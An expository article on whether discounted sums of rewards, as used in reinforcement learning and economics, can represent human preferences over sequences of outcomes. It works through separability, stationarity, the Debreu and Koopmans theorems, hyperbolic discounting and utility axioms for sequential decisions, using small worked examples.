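# Whether summed discounted rewards can represent human preferences over outcome sequences

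## What does a discounted sum of rewards assume about preferences?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) receives a numerical reward after each step and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The usual way to compare two sequences of outcomes is to give each outcome a reward, shrink later rewards by a fixed proportion for every period of delay, and add up the results. Economists have used the same formula since 1937 to model how people trade present consumption against future consumption.

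The formula ranks outcome sequences, which are lists of outcomes in order, one for each period. A person's preference relation specifies, for any two sequences, which one the person likes at least as much as the other. Asking whether a discounted sum can represent that relation can mean three things, and the answers can differ. The first question is whether some choice of rewards and discount reproduces all of the person's rankings. The second is whether a reward model, a function that engineers fit to human comparisons or ratings, will find that choice. The third is whether it is right to build a machine that maximises the result.

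### The formula

Write x_t for the outcome in period t, counting from zero, and r(x_t) for its reward. The value of the sequence, which the field calls its return, is

V = Σ γ^t r(x_t) = r(x_0) + γ r(x_1) + γ² r(x_2) + …

The discount factor γ is usually a number between 0 and 1. Economists tend to write it as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 percent per period.

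Suppose a three-day holiday has one wet, one cloudy and one sunny day, with rewards of 0, 5 and 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 4.5 + 8.1 = 12.6 if the weather improves and 10 + 4.5 + 0 = 14.5 if it worsens. At γ = 1, both orders return 15, and order doesn't matter. A discount factor below 1 therefore always favours having the days in order from best to worst. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, point out the odd implication that, if this applied to all outcomes, people should want a declining standard of living rather than a rising one.

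The formula can represent a preference for having the sun last. At γ = 1.1, the improving holiday scores 17.6 and the declining one 15.5. But the same γ implies that a person with this preference would also want to put off a single sunny day for as long as possible, with nothing else at stake.

### Where the formula came from, and why engineers discount

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the formula in a five-page article in 1937. His main aim was to measure how much more satisfaction one income gives than another, and not only which of the two a person prefers. Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson brought in discounting as a step towards that measurement. Samuelson assumed a constant rate "for simplicity", and near the end of the article he called it "completely arbitrary to assume" that people maximise such a total, since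 this makes satisfaction at each moment depend only on consumption at that moment. He also disavowed any link with welfare. He was therefore not offering the formula as a description of people or as advice to them. Economists still adopted it quickly, which Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute to its simplicity and its likeness to compound interest rather than to any evidence.

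The corresponding claim in reinforcement learning is much bolder. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) tried to find exactly which preferences it holds for. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call it one of the field's dogmas.

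Sutton's wording contains no discount. The simplest reason engineers add one is that total reward can be infinite when a task never ends. An agent that earns 1 per step forever and an agent that earns 2 per step forever both have infinite totals, so the totals cannot rank them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 20, because a constant reward of 1 per step sums to 1/(1 − γ). The Rose-Hulman course slides (2020) introduce discounting for such tasks. Bowling and colleagues also allow γ = 1, which means no discounting, and prefer whichever policy (rule for choosing actions) has the larger expected running total from some step onwards.

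Discounting can also represent the chance that the process ends. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of ending after each step. A reward two steps away then arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the expected undiscounted sum equals the discounted sum with γ = 0.9. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) regard this risk as the most important source of discounting across biology, economics and machine learning. They also note that in practice reinforcement learning mostly treats γ as a setting that engineers choose for computational convenience. It is convenient because the value of a sequence equals its first reward plus γ times the value of the rest, so an agent can use its estimate for the next step to improve its estimate for the current one, without considering all future rewards at once.

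None of these reasons involves impatience. A designer who cares equally about all three days of the holiday, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance each night of having to go home, will score the declining order at 14.5 and the improving one at 12.6. If the designer were certain that the holiday would last all three days, they would be indifferent between the two orders. The γ used in a working system is therefore poor evidence of anyone's time preferences.

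### Four assumptions

The formula combines four assumptions about preferences, and it is possible to give up any one of them while keeping the other three.

One assumption is that a single number can capture each outcome. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Suppose its owner scores each day's driving on safety and timeliness, keeps a separate discounted total for each, and prefers one plan to another only if both totals are higher. Plan A scores 3 for safety and 1 for timeliness every day, and plan B scores 1 and 3. Over two days at γ = 0.9, A has totals of 5.7 and 1.9, B has 1.9 and 5.7, and the owner has no preference between them. If A's safety score rose to 3.1, the owner would still have no preference, whereas a tie would break in A's favour. A single reward function cannot represent this lack of preference, because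 it gives the two plans either equal sums, which makes them tied, or unequal sums, which ranks one above the other.

Because the rewards are summed, the sizes of the gaps between them also matter, as well as their order. In the holiday example, rewards of 0, 4 and 10 for wet, cloudy and sunny days rank individual days the same way as rewards of 0, 6 and 10. But at γ = 1, a wet day and a sunny day total 10 on either scale, while two cloudy days total 8 on the first and 12 on the second, so the preference flips. This is why Samuelson could hope to measure the gaps by watching how people spread their spending over time.

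The most criticized assumption is that outcomes in one period do not affect the value of outcomes in another. Frederick and colleagues give the example of choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. Suppose someone values either dinner at 5 but loses 2 if it repeats the previous night's cuisine. This person prefers Thai after an Italian dinner and Italian after a Thai dinner. A discounted sum would need the reward r(Thai) to be larger than r(Italian) for the first preference and smaller for the second. The repeat penalty alone causes this conflict, since both dinners have the same value every night before the penalty and the discount rate can be constant.

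Outcomes at different times can interact in two ways, which Frederick and colleagues list separately. Last night's dinner may change how much someone enjoys tonight's. Or the enjoyment of each night may be fixed, and the person may still care about the pattern, for instance by preferring 5, 5, 5 to 10, 0, 5. At γ = 1, those two sequences have the same sum. Neither kind of interaction looks like an obvious error. Samuelson himself wrote in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday and would drink tomorrow could be expected to affect how he traded off wine against milk today.

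A discounted sum of rewards also assumes that the reward function stays the same from one period to the next. Someone who prefers ice cream to soup in July and soup to ice cream in January violates this assumption, even though the value of a year's eating may still be a discounted sum of monthly terms. The example depends on the ranking reversing, because if soup and ice cream both merely mattered less in January, changing the weights would be enough. If the reward function can vary freely by period, γ has no separate meaning, since each period's function can absorb its own weight.

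The last assumption is a constant discount rate. Suppose someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The first preference requires r($100) > γ r($110). The second requires γ^30 r($100) < γ^31 r($110), which contradicts the first once both sides are divided by γ^30, so no reward function can represent both preferences. Both can be represented if the discount rate changes with delay. For example, if reward equals dollars and a delay of t days divides it by 1 + 0.25t, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 88, while $110 in 31 days is worth about 12.6 and $100 in 30 days about 11.8. The value is still a weighted sum over periods with a fixed reward function.

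Frederick and colleagues report a good deal of evidence against this fourth assumption. In a 1981 study, Richard Thaler asked people how much money in a month, a year and ten years would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100. If reward is proportional to money, those answers imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. In 2001, Daniel Read compared a two-year delay with the three eight-month delays that make it up, and found roughly equal rates for the three parts but a lower rate for the whole. People may therefore discount more when an interval is divided, rather than less as the delay grows, but a single constant γ fits poorly under either explanation.

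Constancy also requires that the discount rate not depend on what is being delayed. If people discount bananas and holidays at different rates, one would have to speak of what Frederick and colleagues call "banana time preference".

### Two meanings of independence

Economists call the no-interaction assumption independence. They use the same word for a condition on gambles, but Frederick and colleagues warn that the two conditions are "fundamentally different".

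The condition on periods, less ambiguously called separability across periods, is that the choice between two sequences should not depend on outcomes they share in the same period. For example, if two plans for the week have the same dinner on Monday, the choice between them should not depend on what that dinner is.

The condition on gambles comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk, and is called von Neumann-Morgenstern independence to distinguish it from other independence conditions. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with someone who prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same chance of heads. The first coin gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. The condition requires this person to choose the first coin, whatever the chance of heads.

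The two conditions differ in whether the shared item happens along with the other item or instead of it. Monday's dinner and Tuesday's both happen, so the first can spoil or improve the second. The coin delivers only one of the chocolate and the apple, which makes the condition on gambles easier to defend, though people do violate it.

Preferences can satisfy either separability or von Neumann-Morgenstern independence without satisfying the other. The diner who dislikes repetition can value a varied pair of dinners at 10 and a repeated pair at 8, and rank gambles over pairs by their average value. This satisfies von Neumann-Morgenstern independence but violates separability. Someone else might add up the rewards within every known sequence, which satisfies separability, but judge a gamble by its worst total. This person prefers a certain total of 5 to a coin toss between 10 and 4. If another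 coin toss is put in front of both options, with tails leading to a total of 0, the worst total is 0 either way and the person becomes indifferent, which violates von Neumann-Morgenstern independence.

### Any consistent ranking has some formula

A function can still represent the preferences of the diner who dislikes repetition if it assigns numbers to whole sequences. For example, three kinds of weather over three days make 27 possible holidays. Suppose a person can compare any two of them (completeness) and has transitive preferences, so they never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Then the 27 holidays can be ranked in a single list, possibly with ties. Assigning 1 to the worst holiday, 2 to the next and so on, with the same number for ties, gives a function that represents the ranking exactly. The same method works for any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of sequences.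 When there are infinitely many sequences, as when outcomes are amounts of money, adding a continuity condition ensures that such a function exists.

The existence of some function of the whole sequence is therefore a very weak claim, but requiring that function to be a discounted sum is a strong one. For sequences of equal length, the zero point and scale of the rewards don't affect the ranking, so only two adjustable numbers remain for the three-day holiday: γ and the position of cloudy's reward between those of wet and sunny. All 27 holidays must be ranked correctly by adjusting those two numbers. Having so few numbers to adjust makes the formula attractive to anyone who has to learn preferences from a handful of comparisons, but it is also why the formula can fail to match those preferences.

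The dispute about discounted sums is over whether each period's reward can depend on that period's outcome alone. Bowling and colleagues show that a sum is always available if the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. They define the reward as the change in the value of the whole history when that step is added. For the diner, at γ = 1, a second Italian dinner in a row then earns 8 − 5 = 3, while a Thai dinner after an Italian one earns 10 − 5 = 5, and the rewards add up to the right total. But computing these rewards requires remembering the whole history, which they note may be more than any bounded agent or observer can manage.

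## When can preferences between known sequences be written as a discounted sum?

If each period's reward can depend only on that period's outcome, only some preferences can be written as a sum of rewards. Two theorems from 1960 show which ones, for sequences that a person knows for certain. If preferences are separable across periods, they can be written as a sum in which each period may have its own utility function. If they are also stationary, they can be written as a discounted sum. A person's preferences are stationary if putting the same outcome in front of two sequences, which delays both by one period, never changes which one the person prefers.

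### When a sum exists

For three periods, a sum of period utilities has the form

V = u_0(x_0) + u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2)

where u_0, u_1 and u_2 can be quite different functions. The person whose taste for soup and ice cream changes with the season fits this form, with one function for each month. A discounted sum is the special case in which u_t(x) = γ^t r(x).

The central theorem is in Gerard Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reprinted 1983), and Wakker's *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) gives a slightly more general version. The theorem applies when outcomes in each period can vary without gaps, as amounts of money can, and at least three periods matter to the person. Under these conditions, a sum of continuous period utilities can represent the person's preferences exactly when those preferences are complete,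 transitive, continuous and separable.

Continuity means that small enough changes in the outcomes leave a strict preference unchanged. Separability means that how a person trades off outcomes on Monday against outcomes on Tuesday doesn't depend on what happens on other days.

Preferences can meet these conditions even when the periods seem to interact. Suppose someone ranks three days' earnings by multiplying the amounts, so that $5, $5 and $5 scores 125 while $10, $1 and $4 scores 40, though both total $15. The days seem to interact because one poor day reduces the value of the others. But taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking, so u(x) = log x in every period represents this person's preferences. Similarly, a sum can represent someone who prefers enjoyment levels of 5, 5, 5 to 10, 0, 5. Rewards of 0, 8 and 10 for the levels 0, 5 and 10 give totals of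 24 and 18. This preference rules out adding up the enjoyment levels themselves, but not adding up some function of them.

The period utilities are nearly unique. One can add a different constant to each period's function and multiply all the functions by the same positive number, but as Wakker notes, no other change leaves the sum representing the same preferences. So if going from $10 to $20 today adds twice as much utility as going from $10 to $20 tomorrow, it does so in every sum that represents those preferences. A function that only ranks whole sequences does not fix such ratios, because any order-preserving transformation of it gives the same ranking.

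### Why two periods need an extra condition

Separability is much weaker with only two periods. It requires only that the person's ranking of today's outcomes not depend on tomorrow's outcome, and vice versa. Anyone who always prefers more money to less on each day satisfies it.

Suppose someone values two days' earnings at their total plus the smaller of the two amounts. More is always better on either day, so separability holds. This person is indifferent between $1 then $2 and $0 then $4, since both are worth 4. They are also indifferent between $0 then $8 and $4 then $2, since both are worth 8. If period utilities existed, we would have

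u_0(1) + u_1(2) = u_0(0) + u_1(4)

u_0(0) + u_1(8) = u_0(4) + u_1(2)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves u_0(1) + u_1(8) = u_0(4) + u_1(4). The person would therefore be indifferent between getting $1 then $8 and getting $4 then $4. But these sequences are worth 10 and 12 to them, so no such sum can represent their preferences.

For two periods, the extra condition is the Thomsen condition, which requires indifferences always to chain together in the way this person's do not. It is named after a mathematician whose geometric result Debreu used. On a graph with today's amount on one axis and tomorrow's on the other, the condition ensures that one can stretch the two axes until all the indifference curves become parallel straight lines, in which case a sum exists.

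A third day makes the condition unnecessary because separability then applies to pairs of days. Suppose the same person values payments over three days at their total plus the smallest payment. With $0 on the third day, they prefer $1 then $6 (worth 7) to $3 then $3 (worth 6). With $3 on the third day, they prefer $3 then $3 (worth 12) to $1 then $6 (worth 11). Changing the third day's payment, which both sequences share, reverses the preference, so this person now violates separability.

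### From a sum to a discounted sum

Debreu's theorem doesn't relate the periods to each other. The economist Tjalling Koopmans did so in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) while working on a different question, whether impatience follows from simpler assumptions about preferences over an infinite future. He assumed continuity, stationarity, no interaction between periods, some sensitivity to what happens, and that there is a best and a worst sequence.

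Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, fill several gaps in his analysis and give a clean statement of the theorem. It concerns sequences that go on forever. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and the first period must matter. The trade-off between the first two periods must not depend on what comes later, and preferences must be stationary. Two technical conditions limit the influence of the very distant future. Preferences that meet all of these have a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 such that the person prefers whichever sequence has the larger value of

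V = r(x_0) + γ r(x_1) + γ² r(x_2) + …

The converse also holds. Only one γ works, and r is unique apart from its zero point and scale.

Assuming separability for the first two periods is enough, because stationarity extends it to the second and third, the third and fourth, and so on. The preferences can then be represented by a sum u_0(x_0) + u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + …, much as in Debreu's theorem. Adding the same outcome to the front of every sequence moves each original outcome one period later, so the ranking then depends on u_1(x_0) + u_2(x_1) + u_3(x_2) + …. By stationarity, this sum ranks all sequences in the same way as the original. Since period utilities are unique up to a common multiplier and added constants, the new sum must be a rescaled version of the old one. Ignoring the constants, this means u_1 = γu_0, u_2 = γu_1 and so on, for a single number γ. Writing r for u_0 gives u_t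 = γ^t r.

Stationarity therefore rules out a reward function that varies with the season, and weights on later periods that fall by 20 percent in one period and 5 percent in the next.

It remains to show that γ is below 1. If someone gets the same outcome x forever, the total must equal r(x) now plus γ times the same total, which gives r(x)/(1 − γ). If γ were 1, r(x) would have to be 0 for every outcome, and the person would care about nothing. If γ were above 1, the denominator would be negative, so the better outcome, repeated forever, would get the lower score. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this to someone who prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days but prefers bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. Their condition on the distant future excludes such preferences. Over an infinite horizon, impatience therefore follows from the other assumptions, as Koopmans had suspected.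 The argument doesn't apply to finite sequences such as a three-day holiday, where γ = 1.1 can coherently represent a preference for having the sunny day last.

The gaps in Koopmans's original analysis concerned unbounded rewards. Suppose γ = 0.9 and rewards can be arbitrarily large. If a positive reward grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each period, it contributes the same amount every period after discounting, so the sequence's value is infinite. Koopmans never stated which sequences his preferences covered, and Bleichrodt and colleagues show that if they cover all sequences, his other axioms force rewards to be bounded. To allow unbounded rewards, Bleichrodt and colleagues leave out sequences with infinite or undefined sums. They use only preferences to decide which sequences to keep. The person must find the sequence exactly as good as some constant one, and changes far enough in the future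 must not overturn a strict preference.

### Testing a finite list of comparisons

Neither theorem applies directly to the data a researcher can collect, because people make a limited number of comparisons, often between outcomes that do not vary continuously, such as meals or paragraphs of text. For data like these, whether a discounted sum can represent the preferences depends on whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

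If each day of a three-day holiday can be wet, cloudy or sunny, there are nine unknown period utilities, one for each kind of weather on each day. Every comparison between two holidays gives one inequality. For example, preferring (sunny, wet, cloudy) to (wet, sunny, cloudy) requires u_0(sunny) + u_1(wet) + u_2(cloudy) > u_0(wet) + u_1(sunny) + u_2(cloudy). Either some choice of the nine numbers satisfies all the inequalities, or some of the inequalities, repeated if necessary, add up to 0 < 0 after cancelling.

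Here is a contradiction with only two comparisons. Suppose a person likes (a, b, c) less than (b, a, c), but likes (a, b, d) more than (b, a, d). Period utilities would have to satisfy

u_0(a) + u_1(b) + u_2(c) < u_0(b) + u_1(a) + u_2(c)

u_0(b) + u_1(a) + u_2(d) < u_0(a) + u_1(b) + u_2(d)

The left sides and the right sides both add up to u_0(a) + u_0(b) + u_1(a) + u_1(b) + u_2(c) + u_2(d), so the inequalities would require this sum to be smaller than itself. Therefore no period utilities fit these preferences, and no discounted sum does either, whatever the rewards and γ.

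The diner who dislikes repetition has these preferences. Let a and d be Italian dinners and b and c Thai ones. Each dinner is worth 5, and having the same cuisine twice in a row subtracts 2. Then (Italian, Thai, Thai) is worth 13 and (Thai, Italian, Thai) is worth 15. Changing the last dinner to Italian gives 15 for (Italian, Thai, Italian) and 13 for (Thai, Italian, Italian). This person cares about the order of the first two dinners only because of the third.

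This contradiction plainly violates separability, but checking for separability is not enough when there are only finitely many kinds of outcome. For example, suppose the person who values two days' earnings at the total plus the smaller amount can earn $0, $1 or $4 on the first day and $2, $4 or $8 on the second. On a third day, they may also get a mint, worth 0.1. The mint can only break ties, because the money values are whole numbers. All three days matter, and separability holds for every set of days. But the three comparisons that ruled out a sum for two days still hold when neither side includes a mint, so no sum can represent the three-day preferences either.

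If the amounts could vary continuously, a mint on day three would be worth an extra 5 cents on day one when day one has the smaller amount, since each cent then counts twice, and an extra 10 cents when day one has the larger amount. The trade-off between money on day one and a mint on day three would therefore depend on day two, which violates separability. Debreu's theorem relies on fine trade-offs of this kind, which a finite set of outcomes may not contain. Wakker credits Dana Scott and Amos Tversky with finding, in 1964, the conditions that suffice for finite sets. These conditions form an infinite list of longer and longer cancellations, so they cannot simply be checked one at a time. For any particular list of comparisons, however, a computer can solve the inequalities directly.

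### Finding a reward function or showing that there is none

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. A designer ranks trajectories, which are lists of the states an agent passes through and the actions it takes there, but may leave some pairs unranked. The designer wants a Markov reward that gives higher-ranked trajectories higher returns. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

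Their algorithm takes γ as given, so the return is a weighted sum of unknown rewards and each ranked pair gives a linear inequality. It then looks for the rewards that satisfy these inequalities by the widest margin. If that margin is positive, the rewards reproduce the ranking; otherwise, no Markov reward can. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the ranking, but a full ranking can be enormous. With three kinds of weather, a ten-day holiday has 59,049 possible sequences.

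They also give a small ranking for which the answer is no. An agent visits two states in turn and chooses between the same two actions in each. The designer likes both trajectories that use each action once, and dislikes both that repeat an action. A robot that passes two shelves and has to bring back one red and one blue block would be in this position. Writing r_1 and r_2 for the rewards at the two shelves, the returns of the good trajectories add up to

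r_1(red) + γ r_2(blue) + r_1(blue) + γ r_2(red)

The returns of red-red and blue-blue have the same sum as the returns of red-blue and blue-red, so the good trajectories cannot both have higher returns than the bad ones. Abel and colleagues point out that this is true for every choice of γ.

The robot's task becomes easy to represent if the state at the second shelf includes the colour of the first block, because choosing red can then have a different reward for each colour. The designer can represent the diner's preferences in the same way by including last night's dinner in the state. Abel and colleagues' negative result holds because they take the states as given. The designer partly decides what counts as "the current outcome", and a richer description can allow a discounted sum to represent a preference that it otherwise couldn't, but it also adds rewards to learn.

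One experiment tested how often tasks have no matching reward, using 200 random tasks at a time in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies rather than a ranking of trajectories. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no matching reward. Failures are therefore not limited to contrived examples, but random tasks are a poor guide to how often human preferences would have no matching reward.

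When one reward function fits a finite ranking, many others may fit it too. For example, if γ = 1 and the rewards are 0 for a wet day and 10 for a sunny one, a reward of either 6 or 9 for a cloudy day gives the same ranking of all nine possible two-day holidays. But the two rewards disagree about whether three cloudy days are better than two sunny days and a wet one. The cloudy holiday scores 18 with the lower reward and 27 with the higher one, while the other holiday scores 20 either way. Someone who learned only from two-day comparisons could therefore fit them perfectly and still rank longer holidays wrongly. Debreu's near-uniqueness result depends on having a continuum of outcomes to compare.

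### Hyperbolic discounting still adds

Bleichrodt and colleagues describe stationarity as the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model. Its best-known competitor is hyperbolic discounting, the rule that fitted the earlier choices between $100 and $110. A reward R after a delay T is worth

R / (1 + kT)

where k sets how steeply value falls. The value of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, each divided by its own 1 + kT.

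Suppose k = 0.5 per year and someone can choose between a reward of 60 and a reward of 100 two years later. The table shows the value of each reward as both are delayed equally, with constant discounting at γ = 0.7 for comparison.

| Years until the smaller reward | 60, hyperbolic | 100, hyperbolic | 60, constant γ | 100, constant γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 49 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 42 | 34.3 |
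| 2 | 30 | 33.3 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 14.4 | 11.8 |

With constant discounting, the 60 is always worth about 1.22 times as much as the 100, so the person always takes it. With hyperbolic discounting, they take the 60 when it is immediate, are indifferent when both options are delayed by a year, and choose the 100 when the delay is longer. Adding the same empty years before both options reverses the preference, which violates stationarity. If the person keeps measuring delays from the present, they will plan to wait for the 100 but then take the 60 once it is available.

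Preferences remain separable under hyperbolic discounting. Adding a reward of 30 in one year's time to both options in the first row raises each total by 30/1.5 = 20, so the totals become 80 and 70 and the gap is still 10. Any other shared reward, in any year, would also add the same amount to both totals. In Debreu's terms, hyperbolic discounting is a sum with u_t(x) = r(x)/(1 + kt). It differs from exponential discounting only in that the ratio between one period's weight and the next is not constant. The usual one-step update relies on a constant ratio, so engineers need substitutes for it when they train agents with hyperbolic discounting.

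The human evidence for hyperbolic curves comes mostly from single delayed payments, which cannot show whether people add the discounted values of several payments. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, compared seven models on sequences, including two that give the same hyperbolic curve for a single payment but differ when there are several. Twenty-five people, nearly all of them students, chose between an immediate sum and hypothetical payments that began 3 to 84 months later. These were either single payments or three payments of $1,000, 12 or 60 months apart. On average, the four models that discount each payment independently fitted better than the three in which payments affect one another's value, and one of the four fitted best for 17 of the 25 people. Ordinary constant-rate discounting fitted best for seven people, more than any other model. However,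 the answers were noisy, with a typical error of $272, and all the payments in a sequence were the same size, so the experiment could not show whether people prefer sequences that improve. It supports adding for widely spaced sums of money, but is only weak evidence about the shape of the discount curve.

Exponential and hyperbolic curves both assume that a payment's value is a discount for its delay times a utility for its amount. Ericson and Noor (2022), in *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference*, tested this assumption with Amazon gift certificates in a representative sample of Americans, and their results cast doubt on the debate between the two curves. They fixed the amounts and asked how long people would wait for the larger one, whereas most studies fix the dates and ask how much larger the later payment has to be. Their method avoids estimating the utility of money.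 When they assumed the product form, more than half of the people they analysed looked like constant discounters. But a direct test rejected the product form for 68 percent of those analysed, who tended to discount larger amounts less steeply, even between $50 and $90. These figures leave out the 34 percent of the full sample who were too patient to measure and another 26 percent whose choices no discounting model could explain, so they describe relatively impatient people.

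Ericson and Noor use "separable" to describe the product form, meaning that delay and amount have separate effects, not that different periods do. A person who discounts $90 less steeply than $50 can still add up the values of payments in different years, because Debreu's period utilities can be any functions of the amounts, not just one reward function multiplied by a weight for each period.

Such evidence therefore counts against a constant γ and, in the case of large and small payments, against a single reward function. It does not count against summation. To show that someone does not add, a researcher has to find comparisons in which terms of the sums would cancel. The most direct method is to change an outcome that two sequences share and see whether the preference flips, as Loewenstein and Prelec did with sequences of restaurant dinners.

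## What more must hold when the outcomes are uncertain?

Debreu's and Koopmans's theorems are about sequences that a person knows for certain, but most choices are between gambles. Two people can agree about every known sequence and still disagree about gambles. For example, someone who ranks three days' earnings by multiplying the amounts ranks all known sequences the same way as someone who adds their logarithms. Suppose each can choose between $4 a day for three days and a single coin toss that pays either $1 a day or $6 a day for all three days. If the first person judges gambles by the average product, the toss is worth (1 + 216)/2 = 108.5 and the sure sequence is worth 64, so they take the toss. If the second judges them by the average sum of logarithms, the toss is worth ½ log 216, or about log 14.7, and the sure sequence is worth log 64, so they refuse it.

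Reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen. To represent a person's preferences in this setting, a discounted sum has to correctly rank both known sequences and gambles over sequences.

### Four axioms give one number per sequence

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory uses four axioms about gambles, where a gamble is a list of possible sequences with a probability for each. The first two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to gambles as well as to known sequences. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then at some odds the person is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives either A or C. The coins with the apple, the banana and the chocolate illustrated the fourth axiom, von Neumann-Morgenstern independence.

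*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) describes a goal that violates both continuity and independence. A designer ranks plans that carry no chance of some unacceptable event by their average utility. Plans that carry any chance of the event rank below all of these and are compared only by the size of that chance. Continuity fails because no gain in utility makes up for even a tiny chance of the event. Independence fails because two safe plans with different average utilities become equally good once each is mixed with the same chance of the event. No reward function can represent this goal, though there can still be a best policy for it.

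If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can use gambles to measure the utility of each sequence. For the three-day holiday, let three sunny days have a utility of 1 and three wet days 0. If the person is indifferent between another holiday and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of three sunny days and a 30 percent chance of three wet ones, that holiday has a utility of 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the person ranks every gamble by its average utility, and that only the zero point and scale of the utilities are arbitrary.

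However, the axioms don't relate the utilities of different holidays. Of the 27 possible holidays, 25 can have any utilities between 0 and 1, even when two holidays share two of their three days. The diner who dislikes repetition satisfies all four axioms. As with known sequences, rewards that depend on the whole history can always represent such preferences, but rewards that depend only on the latest step require a further assumption.

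### Memorylessness

To find the missing assumption, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) first added memorylessness in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. This means that a person's preference between two gambles over the future that start from the same state doesn't depend on how the person reached that state. Memorylessness resembles Koopmans's stationarity but covers gambles as well as known sequences.

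Write t for a single step and τ for whatever follows it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness exactly when their utility has the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ)

where t·τ is the step followed by the rest, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. Stopping at once has a utility of 0.

For example, suppose a person can stop at once, which is worth 0, or have a future worth 4 or one worth 10. They are indifferent between the future worth 4 and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the future worth 10 and a 60 percent chance of stopping. By memorylessness, they remain indifferent if step t comes first. If t followed by stopping is worth 3 and t followed by the best future is worth 8, then t followed by the middle future must be worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5. Each of these three values equals 3 plus half the utility of the future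 that follows t, so r(t) = 3 and m(t) = 0.5.

The general proof uses the same argument. Because of memorylessness, u(t·τ) and u(τ) rank all gambles over the future in the same way. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they can differ only in zero point and scale. So u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where r(t) shifts the zero point and m(t) changes the scale.

Applying the formula repeatedly to three steps a, b and c gives r(a) + m(a) r(b) + m(a) m(b) r(c). A discounted sum is the special case in which every multiplier equals γ. When the multipliers vary, past steps can change how much the future matters, but not which future is better. The best action therefore still depends only on the current state, provided that the utilities of endless sequences converge. The formula needs only two numbers, r and m, for each kind of step, instead of a separate number for each sequence. If only the day's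 weather matters and there are three kinds of weather, six numbers are enough for holidays of any length.

The person who multiplies daily earnings is memoryless. If we subtract 1 from the product so that an empty sequence is worth 0, then earning x dollars gives a reward of x − 1 and a multiplier of x on the value of what follows. For example, earning $2 and then $3 is worth 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, which is 2 × 3 − 1. The diner who dislikes repetition isn't memoryless unless the state includes last night's dinner.

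Variable multipliers can also violate separability across periods. Suppose a good day has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.8, a bad day has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, and an excellent day has a reward of 10. If the second day is bad, starting with a good day is better, with a total of 1 rather than 0. If the second day is excellent, starting with a bad day is better, with a total of 10 rather than 9. The preference between first days therefore depends on the second day, even though both sequences share it. So memorylessness doesn't guarantee that improving the first part of a sequence improves the whole.

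### Additivity makes every multiplier equal to 1

To get an ordinary sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replaced memorylessness with a stronger axiom, which they call additivity. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person spends Monday and Tuesday at the seaside or gets a voucher instead. In one option, heads brings the trip with a sunny Tuesday and tails brings a $50 voucher. In the other, heads brings the trip with a wet Tuesday and tails brings an $80 voucher. Monday's weather is the same in both. Additivity requires that the choice between these options not depend on Monday's weather, whereas memorylessness requires this only if the voucher is the same in both options. Under additivity, Monday's weather can't change how much better one Tuesday is than the other, measured against something else the person wants, while memorylessness only prevents it from changing which Tuesday is better.

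The proof that additivity makes m(t) equal to 1 uses a single coin toss. Take a future τ worth 10. Getting τ on heads and stopping at once on tails is exactly as good as stopping on heads and getting τ on tails. Additivity lets us put step t in front of whatever heads brings in both gambles without changing the preference. The person is then indifferent between

- t followed by τ on heads, and stopping on tails; and
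- t alone on heads, and τ on tails.

Multiplying both average utilities by 2 gives r(t) + 10 m(t) = r(t) + 10, so m(t) = 1. The same argument works for any future with a nonzero utility.

This version of the theorem does not allow discounting. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest simulating a discount by raising the chance that the process ends. If the process already has a 20 percent chance of ending after a step, simulating a γ of 0.9 requires raising that chance to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 percent. But a person who is impatient even though they know the sequence will continue violates additivity.

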